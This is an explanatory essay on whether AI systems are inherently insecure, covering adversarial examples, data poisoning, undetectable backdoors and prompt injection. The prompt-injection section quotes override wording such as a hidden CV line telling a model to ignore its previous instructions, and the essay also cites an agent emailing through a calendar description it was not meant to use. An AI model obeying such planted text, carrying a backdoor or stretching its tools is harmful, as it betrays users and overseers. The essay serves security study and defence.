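# Are AI systems inherently insecure? The argument, the evidence and the replies

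## What does "inherently insecure" claim about an AI system?

In computer security, people who call AI systems inherently insecure claim that systems built on machine learning have weaknesses that developers cannot remove the way they remove ordinary software bugs. They also claim that the danger grows as these systems become more capable and act with less supervision. Security researchers, government agencies and some AI companies have defended versions of this view, some much stronger than others.

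### Programs, learned models and agents

Programmers write the behaviour of classical software as explicit code. A mail program rejects a wrong password because a programmer wrote an instruction to check passwords, and if the check is faulty, another programmer can find the instruction and correct it. A learned model's behaviour comes instead from numerical parameters, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts in small steps until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. In a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, the examples are text, and the model outputs one likely next word at a time. People choose the data and the procedure, but nobody writes the resulting rules. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that such a model rarely contains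 a simple, local programming error to fix.

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools repeatedly and choosing each next step itself. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model together with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model produces text that names an action, such as searching a mailbox. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then names the next action. Autonomy is how much of this happens without a person approving each step.

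An agent is part learned model and part classical software, and NIST sorts its risks the same way. Some are common to all programs, such as flaws in how the software checks identities or manages memory. Others come from the model. Hostile data can mislead it during training or in use, someone can plant a backdoor in it, and even a model nobody has tampered with can pursue the wrong objective.

A vulnerability is a property of a system that lets someone make it break its security rules. Whether a property matters depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. A mail program that opens without a password may be safe from a stranger on the internet but not from a thief in the office. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's web browser and its built-in agent, describes an attack,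 called prompt injection, by someone who can only send mail. The user asks the agent to summarise unread messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward tax documents to the attacker, and the agent may obey it.

An AI agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gave NIST the example of a user who asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user means the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. Anthropic argues that existing security frameworks have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned. NIST's request covers such cases, though most of the argument about inherent insecurity concerns attackers.

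### The attack surface of a mail program

The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting attack opportunities instead of bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, developed the idea into a systematic metric. They consider three kinds of resource: methods (routines that take data in or send data out), channels (connections such as network sockets) and stored data items that an outsider can also reach, such as files. Each resource gets a number for the damage an attacker could do with it and a number for the effort of gaining access to it. The metric divides damage by effort and adds up the ratios separately for each kind:

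attack surface = ⟨ Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items ⟩

A method's damage potential depends on its privilege, meaning what the operating system allows it to do. A method with full control of the machine scores 5 and one with an ordinary user's powers scores 3. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker needs first, and scores 1 if anyone can reach the method and 3 if the attacker must log in as a user. Courier, a mail server, had 56 entry and exit points with full privilege that anyone could reach (56 × 5/1), 31 with full privilege behind a login (31 × 5/3) and 142 with user privilege behind a login (142 × 3/3). These terms add up to 473.67, although the paper prints 522.00. On either figure, Courier is more exposed than its rival Cyrus, which scores 383.60. For channels the order reverses, with Courier at 2.25 and Cyrus at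 3.25. The metric has no way to combine the dimensions, so an administrator has to decide which one matters more.

The same numbers can be applied to a toy mail program with one user. Every routine runs with that user's privilege. Anyone can have a message delivered, but searching, sending and deleting require a login. One connection accepts mail from the internet. The relevant files are the mailbox, which any stranger can add a message to, and a settings file, which only the user can change. The user then adds an assistant, a language model on the same computer that reads incoming mail, opens web pages, and can search, send and delete mail on the user's behalf. The assistant also keeps a file of notes on what it has read.

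| Dimension | Without the assistant | Added with the assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | receive 3/1; search, send and delete 3/3 each | read mail 3/1; open web pages 3/1; search, send and delete through the assistant 3/1 each | 6, rising to 21 |
| Channels | mail connection 1/1 | web connection 1/1; local link to the model 1/4 | 1, rising to 2.25 |
| Data items | mailbox 1/1; settings 1/3 | notes 1/1 | 1.33, rising to 2.33 |

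Nine of the fifteen points added under methods come from routines that already existed. The code for searching, sending and deleting has not changed, but a stranger can now reach it by writing a message that the assistant obeys. Manadhata and colleagues count a method again for each level of access from which someone can reach it. Security engineers call the assistant in this position a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a business example. A company gives a purchasing agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments under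 the agent's name.

The metric measures exposure, not the number of flaws. A program with a large attack surface may contain few vulnerabilities; the metric's creators say only that an attacker is likely to exploit the existing ones with less effort and to greater effect. The effort term covers only access rights, so an assistant that ignores 99 of 100 malicious messages gets the same score of 21 as one that obeys them all. One could extend the metric to give credit for resistance. If tricking the assistant into searching, sending or deleting were as hard as obtaining the user's login, the methods total would fall to 15. It would also fall to 15 if the user took away the assistant's power to send and delete. Much of the dispute over AI security concerns how much developers can achieve with each approach, making the model more resistant or restricting what the system can do.

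### Four claims in one

The description "inherently insecure" combines four claims, and evidence can support one of them while telling against another:

- Flaws in learned models cannot be fully fixed.
- Autonomy adds entry points and increases the damage an attack can do.
- The threat grows in proportion to the system's capability.
- The result is less secure than classical software.

These claims are logically independent. A chatbot with no tools or private data could have a permanent flaw that hardly matters, while an agent with access to a company's bank account could be dangerous because of a flaw its developer could repair in an afternoon. The claims also require different tests. A defence that kept working against attackers who knew its design would be strong evidence against the claim about repair. Researchers would have to compare the same model with and without tools, or with and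 without human approval, to test the claim about autonomy, and attack weaker and stronger models with equal effort to test the claim about capability. Comparing AI systems with classical software requires a measure that applies to both.

The toy program gives some support to the claim about autonomy, but partly because it is built so that every new resource an attacker can reach adds a positive term to the sum. How much real damage follows is an empirical question.

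### What "inherent" can mean

In the broadest sense, an inherent weakness is one shared by all systems that learn their behaviour from data, whatever their design. Showing that a weakness is inherent in this sense requires a mathematical proof, or at least an argument from the nature of learning. Breaking existing products is not enough, however many fail, because the next design might not have the weakness.

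A weakness can also be inherent in present architectures. Mint, writing for general readers, calls LLMs' failure to separate data from instructions a "systemic weakness". In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier similarly write that prompt injection might be unsolvable "in today's LLMs". The criticism might not apply to a model with a different internal structure.

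In its weakest sense, the claim is that developers could build safer systems but currently do not, because safety costs money or makes the product worse. More spending, regulation or customer pressure could change that without any scientific discovery.

Lohn and Hoffman offer the most explicit definition, which spans these senses. They call a deployed system inherently vulnerable if it contains "vulnerabilities that the vendor recognizes but does not or cannot fix". They give four reasons why a flaw may remain. A perfect fix does not always exist. Retraining the model may cost too much. OpenAI once noticed a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated $4.6 million. Greater security may reduce performance too much. Finally, protection against one attack may make another easier. For example, a defence that stops people from hiding a tank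 in an image can make it easier to make the system detect a tank that is not there.

Of these reasons, only the lack of a perfect fix is about what is possible. The others are trade-offs, which vendors may weigh differently as costs fall or the stakes rise. In practice, the reasons occur together. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers, which small changes to a picture can fool. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the same kinds of changes still fooled it more than half the time.

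On this definition, other software can be inherently vulnerable too. Lohn and Hoffman compare such models to old software that its vendor no longer supports, like the Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017. In both cases, the user takes on the risk. They also caution that attacks on learned models tend to be brittle, which weakens the alarming reading of their argument. A pattern painted on a missile launcher may hide it from an image classifier, but the attack fails if a single video frame from another angle reveals the launcher. This was a fair assessment in 2022, when most of the examples involved image classifiers. It applies less well to text attacks, because the text reaches a mail assistant exactly as the attacker typed it.

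### Who holds which position

OpenAI says prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but that continuous hardening can still reduce the risk. Anthropic says agents bring problems that traditional security frameworks cannot handle, and recommends familiar measures such as isolation and restricted access alongside more robust models. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies, describes agentic AI as harder to secure than traditional digital systems and advises organisations to use it only for low-risk tasks, but also says AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" that belong within existing security practice. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, says many of the security questions are not new, but that agents add new ones because they interpret instructions, while traditional software executes predefined ones.

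Many of the replies to NIST's request share this middle position. NIST's own account of them, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 of the filings and finds that the most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend the existing frameworks instead of building a new regime. Several filers also argued that a model's own refusals are not a sufficient control and that at least one layer of enforcement has to sit outside the model. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the filers sell what they recommend. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several companies are promoting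 their own approach to agent identity as the foundation for a standard, and that the company whose approach is adopted would gain a lasting advantage.

Few of these participants promise a complete fix for the model or think that decades of security practice have become useless. They disagree more about how much risk remains once that practice has been adapted, and about which tasks justify that risk.

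### What "proportionally" could mean

The attack-surface metric doesn't include capability, so the claim that danger grows in proportion to capability needs an interpretation. Anthropic's is that attackers will target agents more often and with greater skill as agents gain access to more valuable things. This is a forecast about attackers' incentives, which the metric also leaves out. In March 2026, Anthropic still thought most attackers could earn more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents.

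Capability could affect the metric in several ways. People give more tools to a model that can use them well, and in the toy program each further tool with user privilege that a stranger can reach adds 3 to the methods total. That increase is strictly proportional to the number of tools, which the owner chooses, and not to capability itself. People may also trust a better model with higher privileges. If the toy assistant had full control of the machine, its contribution to the methods total would rise from 15 to 25. The effort term could rise or fall, because a more capable model may be harder to trick, but attackers have capable models too. OpenAI trained a language model to search for prompt injections against its own browser agent, and expects this automated attacker to improve as the underlying models improve. If damage and effort both doubled, their ratio would not change.

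A simple sum may also understate the effect, because it counts each resource separately and agents can use them together. Anthropic mentions an agent without email access that finds it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The number of ordered pairs of tools rises from 6 with three tools to 90 with ten. If even a modest share of these combinations were useful to an attacker, exposure would grow faster than the number of tools.

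Saying that danger is literally proportional to capability would require a unit for each. The people who apply the metric assign its numbers by judgement, and Manadhata and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on those numbers by measuring two file-transfer programs with different spacings between the values. With a small gap between privilege levels and a large one between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a large gap between privilege levels and a moderate one between access levels, the ranking reversed, with ProFTPD at 1785.3 and Wu-FTPD at 1672.1. Because the metric cannot reliably rank two similar programs, it cannot show that danger doubles when capability does. A looser claim is defensible, which is that more capable agents tend to receive more access, and more access means more exposure unless resistance to attack improves at least as fast.

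The comparison with classical software has a similar problem. Manadhata and colleagues designed their metric to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program. It can show that the toy mail program is more exposed with an assistant than without one, but it wasn't designed to rank language models against spreadsheets. Lohn and Hoffman base their comparison on how the two kinds of flaw arise and how vendors repair them, and the six agencies base theirs on the complexity of agentic systems. Neither group scores AI systems and classical software on one scale, and Wallsten and Oh Lam mention no study that does. They do report requests for the groundwork for such measurement, including agent-specific benchmarks and a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to measure how much security has improved even among agents.

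## Why can flaws in a learned model not be patched like bugs?

The claim that flaws in learned models cannot be fully fixed contrasts them with bugs in classical software, such as buffer overflows. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for an input, such as 64 characters for a user's name. If the program doesn't check the length, a longer name spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who picks the extra characters carefully may be able to take over the program. To fix the bug, a programmer finds the instruction that copies the name, adds a check that rejects longer names, and tests the program with names of 64, 65 and 10,000 characters. The rest of the program stays the same. The vendor then sends every user the same patch, with a digital fingerprint that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

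When an image classifier reads a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, there is no faulty instruction to correct. The parameters that together produce the wrong answer also produce the right answers for other photographs. The developer can retrain the model with the misread photograph and its correct label, but retraining changes parameters that every other answer depends on. Some of those answers may get worse, and the developer can only find out by testing the whole model again. These tests are also less conclusive than tests of an ordinary bug fix. A programmer can check a limit of 64 characters by trying inputs of 64 and 65 characters, but nobody can write a complete rule for what a stop sign looks like, which is why developers use a learned model in the first place.

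*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that flaws were hard to patch in deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Programmers can write an overflow check because they know which inputs are invalid. There is often no simple test for inputs that a model should ignore, such as a picture of a road sign projected onto the road in front of a self-driving car, and a second model trained to reject them is likely to have weaknesses of its own. Updates were also slow because other software depended on the model's outputs. Some systems had to keep the old model running beside the new one until the new one had processed enough data, so known vulnerabilities stayed open for long periods. Lohn and Hoffman add that some models adapt to each user, as a phone's face recognition does, so a single patch may not suit everyone and a digital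 fingerprint cannot confirm that a particular copy is secure.

Some flaws in classical computing have also lacked clean patches. Lohn and Hoffman cite Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in computer processors. Because the flaws were in the hardware, fixes came slowly and reduced computers' performance. Learned models therefore differ from classical software in how often their flaws can be cleanly patched. Software bugs usually can be, but researchers have looked for more than a decade without finding a clean patch for adversarial examples, the best-studied flaw in learned models.

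### How tiny changes add up to a wrong answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a learned model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that an attacker can make one in a single step using backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients during training.

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. This list of sensitivities is called the gradient, and the procedure moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then moves every pixel by the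 same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each sensitivity is positive or negative, so no pixel changes by more than ε.

A linear classifier shows why such a small change can matter. Suppose an image is made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1 and that a photograph of a cat scores +2. An attacker changes each number by 0.01, or 1 percent of its range, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they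 lower it by 3.07, to −1.07, so the classifier no longer labels the image "cat". With ten numbers instead of 3,072, the same attack would have lowered the score by only 0.01.

In general, the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. As long as the weights do not shrink, the shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to any one pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same strength would shift the score far less, typically by about 0.06 in this example, because most of its effects cancel out.

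Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent got 99 percent of the altered digits wrong. A neural network misread 89.4 percent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The researchers concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

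The central assumption of that explanation is that a network behaves linearly near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic holds for linear classifiers but does not fully account for deep networks.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation instead. It examines the set of all images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90 percent confidence. By its estimates, real photographs of one kind of thing vary in only about 20 independent ways, while the network's set varies in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible ways. A set that varies in nearly every possible way lies close to every image, so a small change to any photograph of a dog can make the network label it "cat".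 Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attack better, as the theory predicts, but even the most robust networks had sets far larger than the human equivalent. This is a correlation, and it does not yet give developers a way to shrink the sets. Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples, so developers do not have the known cause that a programmer has when repairing an overflow.

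A resistant network could still exist. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that ignores such changes, but it is hard to find such a network through training.

### Training on attacks

The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer alters images to make the current model misclassify them, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and adjusts the model's parameters. The developer then creates new images against the adjusted model. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, measured with the same one-step attack they had used in training.

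Stronger attacks take many steps, so training against them takes a lot of computation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, describe the method behind the winning entry in the competition that Lohn and Hoffman use as their example. They added layers that filter out the noise an attack creates inside the network, and ran a 30-step attack on every batch of training images, so training took about 30 times as much computation as usual. With the filtering layers, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 79.08 to 65.30 percent. The fall from 79 to 62 percent that Lohn and Hoffman attribute to the winner was in the plain network that Xie and colleagues used for comparison. In the competition, an image counted as correctly classified only if the network withstood all 48 attackers. The winning entry, a related network, scored 50.6 percent.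 Apart from the top two teams, every entrant scored below 10 percent.

Robust models have improved since then, but they are still less accurate than ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the two, using 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model for each of three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000.

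| Collection | Largest change to a pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Part of the accuracy gap on unaltered images exists because the best ordinary models use different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The gap has also narrowed. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unaltered photographs rose from 62.56 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.35 percent for those published in 2024, the year of the newest model on the leaderboard. The accuracy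 figures for attacked images are upper limits, because RobustBench uses a fixed set of attacks and a better attack might fool the models more often.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained models of many sizes on CIFAR-10 images and fitted curves to the results. Their best model correctly classified 74 percent of images under attack. The curves level off near 90 percent, and reaching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips. In a small study, they also found that people score only about 90 percent on the attacked images, because some altered images no longer match their labels. On that estimate, the best model is about 15 points short of human performance.

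Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, nevertheless describe robustness to small pixel changes as largely unsolved, and expect language models to be harder to defend. In image research, the attacker may change each pixel only by up to a fixed amount, and succeeds if the model gives a wrong label. An attacker of a language model can write any text, and may succeed by getting a "harmful" answer, but nobody has a formula for deciding which answers are harmful. Developers can still train the model on known attacks, but they have no well-defined worst case to train against.

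### Attacks outside the laboratory

A common reply is that these experiments give the attacker powers that few real attackers have. Evtimov and colleagues studied deployed systems and concluded that small pixel changes were not a significant concern there. Most attackers cannot edit the image that reaches the model, so they have to place or project something in front of a camera. On video, such objects had an effect in some frames but not others, as in Lohn and Hoffman's example of the painted missile launcher. Even attackers who knew the software and the model thoroughly seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system could lock them out after several suspicious inputs. Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the model as it is and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can update quickly. These defences are the closest equivalent to a patch, although the flaw in the model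 remains.

According to the same study, cruder attacks, such as projecting a false road sign, were more likely in practice and just as hard to stop. Defences built against small pixel changes are not guaranteed to stop them. In 2020 CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn and Hoffman's brief, judged that defenders of machine-learning systems appeared to be losing. It thought robustness was most likely to come from the surrounding system, for example through redundant components and human oversight. Both assessments predate today's language-model agents.

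### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before the model exists, by planting material in the training data that makes the trained model misbehave later. This is called data poisoning. If the model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, the flaw is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. Unlike removing malicious code from a program, deleting the poisoned documents after training does not change the model, because they have already influenced its parameters. The developer has to train the model further or start again without the documents, and starting again only helps if the developer can find them.

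Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, for about $60. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

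Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some normal text, a trigger and then gibberish. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total. An attack counted as a success if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

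A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already marks noticeable damage. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the researchers mixed them with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

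The result removes one reason to think that scale protects a model, but it does not show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and does limited harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the main training run survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that the attacker has to act first, so the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards.

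Newer experiments suggest that the later training matters a great deal. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in a model's behaviour as an agent. When poison made up 0.1 percent of the training data, the trigger survived all the later training and worked at least once in 32 tries on 20 percent of prompts. At rates of 0.01 and 0.0005 percent, it worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. Even the lowest of these rates is about three times the share that made the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, so more complex behaviour may well require more poison. But the low-rate results come from single training runs.

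In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the poison consisted of posts in public web discussions that favoured one of two rival names. Before further training, the effect was about equally strong in models of different sizes. After the models were trained to follow instructions, the larger ones kept less of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. All the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

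### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases it is infeasible to detect a backdoor by examining the finished model. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

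Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The backdoored model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. Someone who can submit inputs but lacks the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. This result does little to distinguish learned models from classical programs, because a dishonest vendor could hide the same check in a classical program that customers can run but not read.

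The second construction does set them apart, because it withstands full inspection. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Even if the bank examines every parameter and all the training data, it has no efficient way to tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly. A similar proof would undermine certificates of robustness. If someone can plant such a backdoor in a training method that produces perfectly robust models, a model with an adversarial example for every input can look exactly like a robust one.

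The proof of this stronger result covers only two simple kinds of model, one based on "random Fourier features" and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The theorem does not extend to large language models, which are far more complex. The proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind but have not proved them. The attacker in the theorem controls the training itself, and so has much more power than someone who plants documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces that an inspector could detect.

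The bank may be able to disable a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. It could add random noise to each application, which would mask the secret change if the bank knows how large such changes can be. A little extra training is less reliable, because the signature backdoor can be built to survive it. The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the algorithm correctly. That would make the company's work considerably more expensive, and it wouldn't help a bank that hired the company to design the model, because there would be no agreed algorithm to check the work against.

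## Why do language models mistake data for instructions?

An attacker who cannot change a model's training data or parameters can still write a document that the model will later read. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content the model reads for its user. For example, a recruiter might use a model to judge whether CVs meet a job's requirements, and one candidate's CV might contain a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which does not publish most of its staff's surnames.

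### One request, one sequence of tokens

Suppose the recruiting software has a standing instruction from its developer, called a system prompt, to score CVs against a list of requirements. The recruiter types "Score this CV for the accountant's post". The software fetches the CV and combines it with the system prompt and the request into one text, with markers that give the role of each part. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has only one embedding per token. The word "approve" therefore gets the same numbers in the developer's instruction as in the candidate's hidden line.

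The embeddings then pass through dozens of layers, in which components called attention heads combine information from different positions. For the token at position i, a head gives every earlier token j a score:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The model computes the list q from the current token and the list k from the earlier one, and both lists have length d. The head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted sum of information from the earlier positions. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) observes that no term in this formula refers to where a token came from. If a head that responds to commands scores the recruiter's request and the hidden line equally, each gets half the weight. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model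 again. The first token might be the start of a score or the word "Approved".

A language model has no separate part that determines which task it performs, so there is nowhere to put a privilege boundary between that part and the CV. Such a boundary would let the CV supply facts for the score but prevent it from replacing scoring with another task. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) shows that untrusted text enters through the same weighted sums that produce the model's refusals and its decisions to use tools.

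The model receives role markers as more tokens in its input and has to learn from examples how much they should matter, even though they look like a boundary and well-written software prevents a document from containing a genuine one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured what models learn. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell placed identical passages of web text inside different role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify which marker surrounded a token from the model's internal numbers. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

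The researchers then put ordinary user messages inside the marker for tool output, where a fetched web page would go. In four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool output, so the style of the text outweighed its label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attacks the probes rated least likely to be user text succeeded 2 percent of the time, and those rated most likely succeeded 70 percent of the time. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles better.

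### What a database can guarantee

Web developers have met a similar problem in SQL, the language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types as a name:

```
"SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types `tom`, the database returns Tom's balance. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit group that works on software security, considers a visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` instead. The quotation mark after "tom" ends the name, so the database reads the rest as part of the command:

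```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every customer, and the database returns all the balances. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap and supplies the name separately:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

Now the database treats the name only as a value to compare with stored names. Given the same input, it looks for a customer literally called `tom' or '1'='1` and finds no match. This works for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of. But a parameter cannot stand in for a table name, and it does not stop a visitor from asking for another customer's balance if the program is allowed to fetch it.

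Sending the CV to a language model in a separate field does not give the same guarantee, because the fields end up in one sequence. The model also has to interpret the CV to score it, whereas the database can compare a name without interpreting it. The same processing that lets "ten years as an auditor" raise the score lets the hidden line affect the answer.

SQL injection took a long time to fade, even though a complete remedy, the parameterised query, was available. Attackers were using it in the 1990s, and David C says the attacks peaked around 2010 because few websites had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, this time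 with no equivalent remedy.

### From a name to an "inherently confusable deputy"

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a joke, and GPT-3 did so, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain such a trick. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack prompt injection for its parallel with SQL injection. He wanted a version of the parameterised query, with one field for instructions and others for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had separate fields and was still vulnerable.

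Four days later, Willison argued in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that a defence that works 99 percent of the time is not good enough, because attackers will keep looking for the cases it misses. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Willison still hoped that AI companies could separate instructions from input. By April 2023, he thought this was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture of the time.

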